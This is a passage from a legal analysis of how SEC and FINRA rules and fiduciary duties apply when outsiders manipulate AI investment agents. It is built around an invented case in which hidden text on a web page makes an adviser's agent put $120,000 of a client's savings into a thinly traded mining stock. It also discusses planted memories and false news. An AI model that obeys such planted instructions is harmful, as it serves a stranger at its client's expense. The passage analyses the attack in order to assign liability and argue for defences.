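The rule covers outsiders only indirectly, however. A firm's policies must prevent violations by the firm and the people it supervises, which doesn't include a stranger who plants a sentence in a web page. The firm needs procedures for its agent because it owes the retiree careful advice, and an agent that follows strangers' instructions cannot reliably give it. When the SEC listed topics for firms' policies in 2003, it was thinking mainly of insiders. The list included the misuse of clients' assets by the adviser's own personnel. It also included protecting required records from unauthorised alteration, which could apply to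 planted memories if an agent's notes about a client count as required records.

### Customer data

Regulation S-P, which contains the Safeguards Rule that Voya violated, deals with outsiders more directly. The SEC amended it in May 2024. According to FINRA's summary of the amendments, a firm must have a programme to detect, respond to and recover from unauthorised access to or use of customer information. The firm must also notify people if someone has obtained their sensitive information, or is reasonably likely to have done so, unless it investigates and finds that substantial harm is unlikely. The notice is due within 30 days of the firm learning of the incident. Larger firms had to comply by 3 December 2025 and smaller ones by 3 June 2026.

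The regulation applies regardless of the intruder's motive or whether the firm gained anything. If planted text led a firm's agent to send the retiree's account details to a stranger, the firm would have to investigate and would probably have to tell her.

Firms must also oversee vendors that handle customer information for them and make sure those vendors report a breach within 72 hours. When a brokerage builds an agent into its app, the developer whose model processes the retiree's balances would probably count as such a vendor. If she connects an outside agent herself, its maker works for her, not the brokerage, so the brokerage presumably has no duty to oversee that maker.

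The amended regulation, like the version Voya violated, does little about bad trades. A lawyer could argue that a hijacked agent makes unauthorised use of the retiree's information when it checks her balance to decide how much of the planted stock to buy, but this would mean reading a privacy rule very broadly.

### The 2017 guidance on robo-advisers

The SEC staff's most detailed advice on automated advisers dates from February 2017, when the Division of Investment Management published guidance for robo-advisers. It covered disclosure, questionnaires and compliance programmes.

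The staff wanted firms to tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what it assumes, what its limits are and when a human might override it. They also wanted firms to describe any third party's role in developing or running the algorithm, along with any conflict of interest. One example was a supplier that offers a firm a cheap algorithm and earns fees on the products the algorithm picks. The staff had therefore considered software that steers clients for someone else's benefit, but they assumed that the firm would have a contract with that party and could disclose the arrangement.

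The advice on questionnaires addressed the lack of a human adviser who could ask follow-up questions. The staff suggested that firms check whether their questions gather enough information, explain the difficult ones, and alert clients whose answers seem inconsistent. Some of this matters less now because an agent that chats with a client can ask follow-up questions, but checking for inconsistencies could also help reveal tampering. If the retiree said in March that she could not afford a large loss, and the agent's notes in June describe her as an aggressive investor, the firm should want to know who changed the notes.

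The staff listed subjects that a firm should consider covering in its written compliance policies. These included testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, telling clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios, overseeing any outside developer, and preventing, detecting and responding to cybersecurity threats.

Most of the list suits an agent if "code" includes the model and its instructions. But the staff treated testing and cybersecurity as separate subjects, which made sense when software misbehaved because of a bug and attackers had to break in. A false takeover story can mislead an agent that has no bug, and the person who posts it doesn't need to break into the firm's systems. A firm could therefore test its code thoroughly and secure its network without ever testing how its agent responds to false news.

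### What examiners look for

The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026, announced in November 2025, included whether firms describe their AI accurately, whether automated recommendations fit the client, and whether firms have adequate procedures for supervising AI. They also included readiness for the amended Regulation S-P, which sets requirements for incident response and vendors, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke listed a focus on AI-based cybersecurity risks among the main changes from the year before.

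The SEC's fiscal 2027 exam priorities, released on 23 October 2026, keep conflicts of interest near the top, as Almazora reported in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026). Examiners will look at how advisers earn money from clients' accounts and whether a product's costs, liquidity and volatility suit the client. At brokerages, they will review recommendations to older investors and recommendations about which type of account to open. A message urging a customer to open an agentic account could count as an account-type recommendation.

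Examiners will also look at how firms defend themselves against cyberattacks that use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. In these attacks, criminals use AI for tasks such as writing convincing phishing emails. Prompt injection instead targets the firm's own AI, and a person can carry it out with an ordinary text editor. A firm could prepare well for AI-powered attacks and still leave its agent exposed to prompt injection, although a thorough examiner would presumably ask about both.

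Examiners following the priorities on unsuitable products could detect some manipulation from the investments it leads to. If they found a thinly traded stock in the retiree's account, they would ask why the firm thought it suited her, and the firm would struggle to justify the purchase if its agent had simply read about the stock on a web page. But examiners review only a sample of accounts, often long after the trades.

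InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners have also been asking how firms train and supervise their staff on AI. Staff training and supervision help when an employee misuses a chatbot, but much less when the agent deals directly with the customer and no employee sees the exchange.

### "Don't wait" and the November roundtable

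Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, acknowledged in a speech on 3 February 2026 that it was still unsettled whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration, and who would be responsible for their errors, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). He thought worries about liability were slowing the industry but "should not be insurmountable", as quoted in Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026).

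Daly also invited firms to ask for no-action letters, according to Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026). In a no-action letter, the staff tell a firm they will not recommend enforcement if it does exactly what it has described. A firm could use one to find out whether particular limits on its agent would satisfy the staff. However, the letter would not stop a customer from suing, and the firm would have to describe its agent's weaknesses to the regulator.

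By October, Daly was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That leaves advisers free to adopt AI now, but it suggests they should not expect the lack of guidance to excuse weak controls. Daly's advice did not settle the questions he had raised in February.

The SEC then held a public roundtable on 9 November to discuss "machine-understandable data" and AI, including their risks and costs and how the SEC could support their use, according to *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026). Machine-understandable data is information in a format that software can interpret reliably, such as a company report in which every figure has a standard label. The roundtable produced no rule, and its programme was not about advisers' duties.

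The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, touched on one cause of manipulation when he cautioned that the technology depends entirely on the integrity of its inputs, as Bulusu reported in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (2026). Better official data would help an agent that checks a claim about a company's revenue against its filings. It would not help with a rumour about an arrest that morning, because no filing would exist yet, and a standard format would not stop an agent from following an instruction on a web page.

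### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA has written about agents more directly than the SEC has. It started with Regulatory Notice 24-09, published in June 2024, which did not discuss agents but reminded brokers that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether the broker built it or bought it. The most important of these rules is Rule 3110, which requires a broker to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. If that system uses AI, FINRA expects the firm's policies to cover matters such as the model's reliability and accuracy.

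FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA listed seven risks. An agent might act without human approval, exceed its user's authority, take steps that nobody can trace, or disclose sensitive data. It might also lack specialist knowledge, pursue a badly designed goal, or have the usual faults of generative AI, such as inventing facts.

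Every item on the list describes an agent going wrong by itself, though some also fit an attack. An agent that buys the planted stock has exceeded the retiree's authority, and a limit on its trades would help whether an outsider or a mistake caused the purchase. But a firm that used the list to plan its tests would probably test for mistakes, and might never test the agent on a hostile web page.

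The cybersecurity advice in the same report comes closer to addressing manipulation by outsiders. FINRA suggests that firms assess whether their security programmes cover the risks of their own and their vendors' use of generative AI, which would include prompt injection. It also recommends giving every account, human or not, only the access it needs. But neither the section on generative AI nor the list of threats, which includes QR code scams and malware that keeps changing its appearance, mentions prompt injection.

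On 27 January 2026, FINRA published observations from its talks with brokers (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six types of agent that firms were exploring, from customer-service agents to ones that devise and carry out trading strategies. He noted that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes. He repeated the seven risks and asked firms for feedback, but added no new controls.

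FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, warns that AI agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound errors that begin with made-up information. It suggests specific limits on what agents can access. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

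| FINRA document | Scope and authority | Human checkpoints | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice 24-09 (June 2024) | Nothing specific to agents | General duty to supervise | Nothing specific to agents |
| 2026 report (December 2025), FINRA | Consider limits on agents' behaviour, actions and decisions | Consider where a person should oversee the agent | Consider tracking actions and decisions, and storing prompts, outputs and model versions |
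| Observations (January 2026), Ruppert | Agents may exceed the user's authority | Oversight varies between agents | Agents' reasoning may be hard to trace |
| 2027 report (December 2026), Almazora | Narrow access, with no reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems | Risk from agents with little or no human validation; clear authority to shut them down | Detailed activity logs |

FINRA's suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems would protect the retiree better than anything else in the table, because it works however an outsider fools the agent. But it is hard to reconcile with agentic trading, including the built-in agents Robinhood had announced ten weeks earlier, whose purpose is to place orders. FINRA may have been thinking of agents that do a brokerage's internal work, such as summarising documents, and don't need to trade. If it also meant customers' agents,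 it was advising against a product that one of its largest members was already selling. Either way, the suggestion does not make the product unlawful.

Detailed logs cannot stop the purchase, but a firm can use them to establish that the agent read a particular page a minute before placing the order. To be much use after an attack, a log has to include what the agent read as well as what it did. Storing prompts, as FINRA suggested in 2025, would capture the planted sentence if the firm kept the model's whole input, not just the customer's request. If a planted memory caused the trade, the firm would need records going back months.

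FINRA takes the threat from outsiders seriously elsewhere in the 2027 report. Almazora reports that FINRA has seen a notable rise in criminals using stolen passwords to take over accounts. Increasingly, they steal a broker's login, which opens every account the broker handles, and use those accounts to push up the price of small-company stocks. An outsider who hijacked many customers' agents could push up prices the same way without stealing a password.

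The usual defences against account takeovers would miss an agent hijacked to buy an obscure stock. In its 2026 report, FINRA recommended checking for logins from unfamiliar browsers or places and for unusual transfers to other people's accounts. But a hijacked agent logs in as it always does, and the money stays in the customer's account as shares. A brokerage would have a better chance of catching the attack if it looked for many agents suddenly buying the same obscure stock. It could do this even for outside agents, because it sees their orders.

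SEC and FINRA examiners can't reach everyone involved. FINRA oversees brokers, and the SEC examines registered firms, so a start-up that sells trading agents without registering, or a developer that considers its assistant a general tool, may never hear from either regulator.

### Should the rules stay technology-neutral?

The SEC and FINRA have mostly kept to rules that do not depend on the technology a firm uses. The SEC proposed a rule on predictive software in 2023 but later withdrew it.

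There are good reasons to keep the rules technology-neutral. Commissioner Hester Peirce noted in *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence* (2025) that the securities industry has moved from the ticker to the telephone to the computer terminal and now to AI. A broker who lied to a customer was liable whichever of these he used. A firm also cannot avoid a technology-neutral rule by renaming its software.

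Detailed rules can also go out of date before they take effect. The SEC adopted the Regulation S-P amendments in May 2024 and gave smaller firms until June 2026 to comply. A rule on AI agents adopted the same day would have predated MCP by six months. A rule requiring a particular filter would have been even worse, because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the twelve published defences they attacked. Such a rule might have forced firms to keep paying for a filter that no longer worked.

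The main complaint about neutral rules is that firms can't tell what complies. A firm must have "reasonably designed" policies, but no regulator has said whether an agent that resists 97 per cent of indirect attacks is reasonable, or whether a retiree's agent needs her approval for a $10,000 trade. The House Democrats who wrote to the SEC in June asked for this kind of detail. Other rules for brokers are easier to apply. The SEC's Market Access Rule, for example, requires a broker that sends orders directly to an exchange to block any that exceed preset credit limits, which its engineers can set and test.

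FINRA's cautious wording adds to the uncertainty. The regulator lists controls that firms "may want to consider" and says it requires none of them, yet the law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or modified quality checks. A cautious broker will therefore treat the suggestions as requirements, even though a competitor can ignore them and offer customers an agent that trades without asking first.

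In an industry survey, 85 per cent of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points from 2025 (Almazora, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*, 2026). But few have adopted clear policies on human oversight or on how vendors should handle cybersecurity (Shaw, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, 2026). Vague guidance may be part of the reason, though firms could also be slow because controls cost money and no regulator has yet punished anyone for lacking them.

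The argument for neutrality is strongest for binding rules, which are slow to change, but it is a weak reason to leave specifics out of documents that staff can rewrite every year. Without a new rule, FINRA could add prompt injection and false news to its list of threats and suggest that firms test their agents against both, and SEC examiners could ask to see the results.

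## Does an adviser breach its duty when its agent is manipulated?

None of the SEC's cases answers this question directly, so this section uses an invented one. A registered investment adviser runs an AI agent for a client who is 60, has $400,000 in savings and has told the firm he can accept moderate risk. He pays 1 per cent a year, or $4,000, and lets the agent trade without asking him first. While looking for ways to improve his returns, the agent reads a web page about a small mining company. Hidden text on the page instructs AI agents to buy the company's stock at once. The agent sells some of the client's funds and puts $120,000 into the stock, which is so thinly traded that the order makes up most of a normal day's volume.

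The firm owes the client a fiduciary duty because it is registered and charges for its advice. It has no connection to the mining company, and nobody on its staff knew about the page.

### Was the stock suitable?

An adviser's duty of care includes a duty to give suitable advice. In 1994 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made this duty explicit. It never adopted the rule, but it still holds advisers to the duty. FINRA's suitability rule binds brokers and not this firm, but FINRA has explained some of the relevant terms. Risk tolerance means how much of the original investment a customer is able and willing to lose in the hope of a higher return. Liquidity needs concern how quickly the customer may have to turn an investment into cash without losing much of its value.

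The purchase looks bad on both counts. It puts 30 per cent of his savings into one company, and if the stock fell by half he would lose $60,000 with perhaps five or ten working years left to replace it. If he needed the money quickly, his own selling could push the price down further. The SEC says advisers should generally apply "heightened scrutiny" before putting retail clients into penny stocks or other thinly traded securities, and nobody did so here.

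The firm could reply that advisers judge an investment against the client's whole portfolio. That would be a fair defence of a $4,000 holding in the mining company, but not of a $120,000 one. A customer can also have different risk profiles for different accounts, but FINRA expects a broker to have evidence that he wanted this, and does not let the broker use one account's profile to justify a purchase in another. A persuasive rationale written by the agent would not help much either. In FINRA's view, documentation does not make an unsuitable recommendation suitable, which matters more now that software can write a rationale in seconds.

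Suitability depends on the investment and the client, so he would not have to prove that anyone attacked the agent. But the standard does not cover manipulation that leads to an ordinary-looking investment. If the hidden text had steered the $120,000 into a mainstream bond fund with unusually high fees, the fund might well have suited him, but the problem would lie in how the agent chose it.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

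Negligence is enough to violate section 206(2), but a reasonable adviser does not have to guard against dangers that nobody could foresee. The firm might therefore first argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

By mid-2026, it would have been hard to believe an adviser who claimed not to know that outsiders could manipulate its agent. In June, LLRX's *Prompt Injection* (2026) described the attack to practising lawyers as one of the biggest vulnerabilities of AI agents and discussed how to limit the damage from a compromised agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges that developers still have work to do on prompt injection and poisoned memories. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), reports that Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in banks over risks that included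 prompt injection. Model developers' published attack rates are further evidence that the risk was known.

Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its exact details, so the firm may not escape liability by arguing instead that it could not have foreseen this particular page. If the attack used a new technique, the firm would have a better excuse for failing to block the text, but not for letting the agent put 30 per cent of a client's savings into one stock. A firm that knows some attacks will succeed can foresee the need to limit what a hijacked agent can buy.

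### What would a careful adviser have checked?

Human advisers can be deceived too, and being deceived is not in itself a breach. The SEC's case against Hennessee Group, a New York firm that recommended hedge funds, gives some idea of when the SEC considers it one. From February 2003 to August 2005, about 40 of the firm's clients invested millions of dollars in the Bayou funds on its recommendation. Bayou's managers were inventing their results, and the clients lost most of the money. Hennessee had also been deceived, but the SEC (2009) found that it had violated section 206(2), and the firm and its principal paid $814,644.

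Hennessee had promised clients a five-stage investigation of every fund. One stage was an analysis of the fund's portfolio using its brokers' records, according to SEC Actions' *Failing To Conduct Due Diligence*. When Bayou refused to hand over its trading data, Hennessee dropped the analysis and relied on Bayou's own claims. Bayou also gave contradictory answers about who audited it, and Hennessee did not follow them up. The auditor was a sham, and public records named one of Bayou's principals as its registered agent, so a simple search could have exposed the fraud.

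A careful adviser would have made similar checks on the mining company, looking at its filings and trading volume and asking whether anyone unconnected with it supported the claims on the page. Software can do much of this in seconds, so the firm has less excuse than Hennessee for skipping it. Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* compares using an AI system that nobody has validated to relying on an outside analyst without checking the analyst's work.

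Hennessee broke a specific promise to its clients and ignored warning signs over a long period. A firm would have a much better defence if it had made no such promise and its agent had relied on a false takeover report that was backed by a forged filing and repeated on several news sites.

The agent that bought the mining stock was hijacked rather than deceived, so its case is closer to that of GW & Wade, a Massachusetts adviser. The firm kept blank transfer letters that clients had already signed, for more than 900 accounts. In June 2012 someone broke into a client's email account and asked the firm to wire money to a foreign bank. The impostor gave excuses for not being able to phone, such as being at a funeral. Staff filled in a letter with a photocopied signature and sent the money. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of GW & Wade, LLC* (2013), they sent $290,000 in three wires before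 anyone discovered the fraud.

The SEC faulted GW & Wade for having no procedure to confirm emailed requests. The firm repaid the client and paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered unrelated failings such as overcharging. The SEC brought the charges under rules on custody, compliance, records and filings, so the case does not decide what the duty of care requires, but it does show what the agency expects of a firm that outsiders can trick. An AI agent with standing permission to trade carries much the same risk as signed letters kept on file, because anyone with a convincing message can use either one.

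Some people catch such frauds by instinct. InvestmentNews' *Heading off hack attacks* describes an email from a client's account that asked Mark Reed's advisory firm to wire $51,000 to Hong Kong for a condominium. The firm knew at once that something was wrong because the email misspelled "condominium" and left out the usual small talk about the Cardinals. An agent might not notice a change of tone, and attackers can now use language models to correct their spelling.

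A procedure is more dependable. After the fraud, GW & Wade required staff to confirm transfers with clients by telephone and began making its access to most outside accounts read-only. The adviser in the invented case could have capped any single stock at 5 per cent of the client's savings, or $20,000, and required the client's approval for any thinly traded stock. Neither step depends on detecting the hidden text. With no limit on the size of a purchase, the firm has a weak case, whereas if it had taken both steps and the client had still lost some money, it could reasonably argue that it had been careful.

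### Would monitoring have caught the trade?

The firm charges a yearly percentage, so its duty to monitor the account is relatively extensive. However, an adviser and client can agree on how often the adviser will check, if the client gives informed consent. With quarterly reviews, the mining stock could stay in his account for three months. A daily report listing every client with more than 10 per cent in one stock would have shown it that evening.

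By then it might have been too late to avoid a loss. The owner of the page may have sold his own shares to the client at an inflated price, and selling $120,000 of a thinly traded stock could take days or push the price down. Monitoring would have limited the damage, but only a check before the purchase could have prevented it.

The legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a serious problem for a compliance officer reading logs, but less serious for an automatic limit, which works as fast as the agent and applies regardless of why the agent chose a stock. The firm should also avoid having the agent review its own trades, because if the hidden text had left a false rule in the agent's memory, the agent might apply the same rule in its review.

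Monitoring is more useful when an attack affects many clients. If the agent bought the mining stock for 40 clients in one morning, the last client would have a stronger complaint than the first, because the earlier purchases should have alerted the firm. GW & Wade's third wire was harder to excuse than its first for much the same reason.

### Which precautions are worth the cost?

If the firm has 100,000 clients and one in 10,000 loses an average of $20,000 to a successful manipulation each year, the firm can expect ten incidents and $200,000 in client losses a year. A control that costs $150,000 a year and stops 80 per cent of the losses would save clients $160,000, so it is worth buying.

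Judge Learned Hand proposed a test of this kind in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. He wrote that a precaution is due when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

For a control that only reduces the risk, the right-hand side is the expected loss it prevents. Here the control costs $150,000, which is less than the $160,000 expected loss it prevents, so a firm that did not use it would be negligent.

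The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If incidents were half as common, the control would save only $80,000 and fail the test. A firm with 10,000 clients would expect to lose only $20,000 a year, so it would have no reason to buy the same control at the same price. Nobody has good figures for how often these attacks succeed against real customers. The average also doesn't show how clustered the losses could be. One page can mislead every agent that reads it, so a firm might have no incidents for years and then hundreds in a day.

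Even with perfect figures, fiduciary care requires more than a cost test. The control costs $1.50 per client and saves each client $1.60 on average, a net gain of only ten cents. But a man nearing retirement might pay more than $1.60 to avoid a small chance of losing $20,000, for the same reason that he insures his house. The SEC says an adviser must adopt the client's "goals, objectives, or ends", so the firm should ask what the protection is worth to him as well as whether it saves more than it costs.

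The firm also owes its duty to each client individually. It must reasonably believe that an investment is in that client's best interest, and it cannot base that belief on 99,990 other clients having had no trouble this year. The calculation also leaves out the option of a narrower service. A firm that cannot afford to protect an agent that trades freely could offer one that only makes recommendations or only buys from a list of approved funds.

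Cost still matters, because the duty is to take reasonable care and clients pay for precautions through their fees. If the law required every possible check, many people with modest savings could not afford advice. But a cap on the size of a single holding costs very little, so the firm could not use expense as an excuse for lacking one.

### Is a manipulated agent disloyal?

The firm may have been careless, but it is less clear that it was disloyal. The difference matters because taking care is no defence to disloyalty, just as Capital Gains could not defend itself by showing that it honestly believed in its tips. If every manipulation were a breach of loyalty, even a firm with excellent safeguards would breach its duty whenever an attack succeeded.

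On the narrow view, the duty of loyalty concerns the adviser's own interests, and the firm did not breach it because it gained nothing from the attack. An English court took this view in 1996 in *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, a case about a solicitor's careless report to a mortgage lender. Lord Justice Millett said that breach of fiduciary obligation means disloyalty, that "mere incompetence is not enough", and that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" has not been unfaithful.

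This helps American advisers less, because the Advisers Act makes care part of the fiduciary duty, so incompetence can breach it. But the SEC also defines loyalty in terms of the adviser's own interests, and it did not accuse GW & Wade of disloyalty for sending a client's money to an impostor. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* divides the duties of an AI system's deployer in the same way. Loyalty would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting a user's emotional reliance, while care would require competence. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want developers and deployers to owe users a duty of loyalty, but they define it as freedom from those companies' undisclosed conflicts of interest. They mention prompt injection as a security risk.

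Under the broad view, the question is whom the agent served. The client gave it authority over his savings, and it used that authority for the owner of the mining stock, as a bribed adviser would have. The client loses the same amount either way. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that under agency law, everything an agent does within the relationship must be for the benefit of the principal, the person it acts for. The *Restatement*'s rule against benefiting a third party also supports this view. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* proposes testing whether agents are free from "undue influence from third-party interests" as well as from their providers' conflicts. That is a sensible thing to want from a product, but the proposal is not a statement of current law.

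Part of the disagreement comes from treating the software as if it could be loyal. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that it cannot be, because loyalty requires human judgement and a motive to protect oneself. An AI agent's behaviour results from its training, its provider's policies and instructions that the user never sees. If that is right, we have to ask whether the firm was loyal, and the firm did not choose to serve the stock's owner.

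The broad view also covers too many cases. Hennessee's recommendations served Bayou's managers, and any adviser who believes a fraudster's story in effect serves the fraudster. If that were disloyalty, it would no longer matter whether the adviser had investigated carefully. The narrow view is therefore the better account of current US law, although no court has applied it to a hijacked agent.

The firm could still be disloyal in how it exposed the client to the attack. Suppose it earned a fee on every trade and switched off approvals because clients made fewer trades when they had to approve them. Its own interest would have helped cause the loss, even though an outsider wrote the text. The SEC would need evidence of that motive, such as internal emails, since a firm might also remove approvals because clients found them annoying.

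### Paid placement

Sellers also pay openly to influence what people buy, which makes it harder to separate manipulation from conflicts of interest. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent would breach the duty of loyalty by doing this.

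The mining company could promote its stock to the client's agent in several ways:

| How the company promotes its stock | Does the adviser gain? | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| It pays the adviser to have the agent favour the stock | Yes | Loyalty |
| It pays a data service for a high ranking, and the service gives the adviser a discount | Yes, indirectly | Loyalty and care |
| It pays a website for a high ranking, and the agent treats the ranking as independent | No | Care |
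| It hides an instruction in a web page | No | Care |

Larry Grossman's case resembles the first row. He advised clients to invest in funds that paid him referral and consulting fees he had not disclosed, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Larry C. Grossman* (2016). InvestmentNews' *Two advisers owe $6.3M for selling hedge funds linked to Madoff* describes an SEC complaint alleging that the fees came to $3.4 million and that he failed to investigate the funds and never discovered their link to Bernard Madoff's fraud. Grossman was himself deceived, but that did not excuse his conflict of interest.

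The middle rows are harder because the payments are indirect. An adviser might not know why a data service is cheap or how a website ranks stocks. Once the adviser learns that the rankings are for sale, it can no longer treat them as independent research, even if it receives nothing. If it also benefits, it has a conflict to disclose.

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect the results. If an investment agent disclosed as little, a client's account would look much the same whether the adviser had been paid to favor an investment or an outsider had manipulated the agent into recommending it, so investigators would have to find out who had paid whom.

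### What can disclosure and consent cure?

The firm might have told the client in its contract that outside content could influence the agent. But in the SEC's view, disclosure does not replace the duty to act in his best interest. A warning about planted text would not make the mining stock suitable for him or replace a limit on the size of the purchase.

The warning could even hurt the firm. Advisers must give clients a brochure that describes their methods of analysis and explains the material risks of each significant method. An agent that reads the open web probably counts as a significant method. The SEC expects advisers to consider the risks they disclose when deciding which clients an investment suits. If the firm warned in its brochure that strangers could mislead the agent, it could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

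The firm also cannot avoid its fiduciary duty by having the client waive it. Some contracts contain a "hedge clause" that disclaims the adviser's liability for certain losses. The SEC sees "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser could lawfully use one to disclaim liability that a retail client cannot waive. Even if the clause states that the client keeps his non-waivable rights, it is likely to mislead him into not using them. Marks would go further and bar companies from using boilerplate terms to disclaim the fiduciary duties of AI systems.

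Consent is more useful for defining the service. The client could agree that the agent may put no more than $20,000 in total into small companies, or that the firm will review his account every quarter. The *Restatement*, which the SEC quotes on this point, gives more weight to consent to a specific type of transaction than to a general release, because the client can see what he is risking. A client who agrees to the $20,000 limit knows what he is deciding, unlike one who accepts "all risks of AI."

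His approval of the trade itself might help the firm, but only if the screen had shown him where the argument for buying the stock came from. Even then, the firm would have recommended an unsuitable investment.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure can do much for people who use agents, because it works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they dislike the terms. These consumers may also never see the options an agent rejected. The SEC does not require an adviser to confirm that each client has understood a conflict of interest, but the adviser cannot rely on a client's consent when it should know that the client has not understood. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to a retail client, the adviser must remove it or reduce it enough to be able to explain it.

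### How far can an adviser delegate to software?

The firm might finally argue that it sensibly delegated investment decisions to a capable system. Trust law has the most developed rules on delegation. American trustees once had to make investment decisions themselves, but most states have now adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which lets them delegate. Palkowski explains in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that a trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing an agent, setting the terms of its authority and periodically reviewing what it does. A Pennsylvania court held in *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005) that a trustee who does all this is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions.

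The Act does not define "agent", and Palkowski found no state or federal statute that categorically bars AI systems from serving as agents. He concludes that a trustee can probably delegate to an AI system but cannot rely on it passively. The Act governs trustees, so it applies to the adviser in the invented case only by analogy.

The protection in *Cooper* makes sense when a trustee delegates to a person or company, because the Act requires that delegate to use reasonable care too, so the beneficiary still has someone to hold responsible. Software owes no duty and has no money. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a human agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery spends $150 and has to pay the difference himself, which an AI agent could not do. If delegating to software released the adviser from responsibility, the client might have no one to hold responsible for the $120,000 purchase.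 An adviser can let software choose investments, but it should therefore remain answerable for the choices, as Marks also argues.

The conditions for delegation are still a good guide to whether the firm was careful. Choosing an agent prudently would include testing it on hostile web pages as well as looking at its past returns. Palkowski warns that trustees may struggle to show they chose prudently when a system's reasoning is opaque. Reviewing the agent would include checking it for changes after the developer updates the model.

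The firm's position is weakest on the terms of the authority it gave its agent. Palkowski says a trustee should specify which assets the system may buy, how far it must diversify and how easy its holdings must be to sell, and should keep major decisions for itself. The firm was imprudent, even before anyone planted the text, to let its agent put 30 per cent of a client's savings into a single thinly traded stock.

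The firm could have set better terms without understanding the model. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that control over an agent's behaviour is spread across the model's weights, instructions, tools and safety filters, and that the user cannot observe or change any of them. That was true of the client, but the firm decided which tools the agent had and could have rejected any order above $20,000, even if it knew little about the weights.

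## Who bears the loss when a manipulated agent harms a customer?

Suppose the mining stock that the adviser's agent bought for $120,000 loses half its value, costing the client $60,000. Even if he proves that the firm breached its duty, he can recover the money only if he has a legal claim that covers this kind of loss and a defendant who can pay. The SEC sometimes collects money for clients, as it did from Betterment, but it chooses its own cases and may never investigate his.

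### The attacker

The person who planted the text is the most blameworthy defendant. The client could sue him for fraud under state law. Federal law also lets investors sue people who manipulate the price of a security, and courts allow private suits under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned both kinds of federal suit in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors, Inc. v. Lewis* (1979), which limits what clients can recover from advisers.

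Under Rule 10b-5, an investor must normally show that he relied on the deception. The client never saw the web page, so he would have to argue that the agent's reliance counts as his own. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors who had not read a false statement rely on the market price it distorted. But this applies only to stocks that trade in an efficient market, and a thinly traded mining stock probably doesn't.

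Finding the attacker and recovering the money can be difficult, since he may be anonymous, live abroad or have spent it. He probably had to sell shares to profit, so brokerage records could identify him, but a regulator can obtain those records much more easily than a private investor can.

### The adviser

The Advisers Act creates the fiduciary duty but gives clients almost no way to enforce it. In *Transamerica*, a shareholder of a real-estate trust sued the trust's adviser, alleging that the adviser had charged excessive fees and caused the trust to buy inferior securities from an affiliate. The Court held, five to four, that clients cannot sue for damages under section 206. Section 215 makes contracts that violate the Act void, so a client may have the contract cancelled and recover what he paid, less the value of what he received. In a footnote, the Court ruled out compensation for any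 fall in the value of his investments.

The client in the mining case pays $4,000 a year, so if he had been with the firm for one year, he could recover at most $4,000 this way, against a loss of $60,000. Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that every federal appeals court to consider the question had allowed damages.

The current U.S. Supreme Court is unlikely to allow more. In *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2026), an activist investor tried to sue under a similar section of the Investment Company Act, which Congress passed alongside the Advisers Act. The majority refused to infer a right to sue. It did not overrule *Transamerica*, but described that case as approving only a "limited private remedy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that people who want a contract cancelled usually get their right to sue from another source, such as state law.

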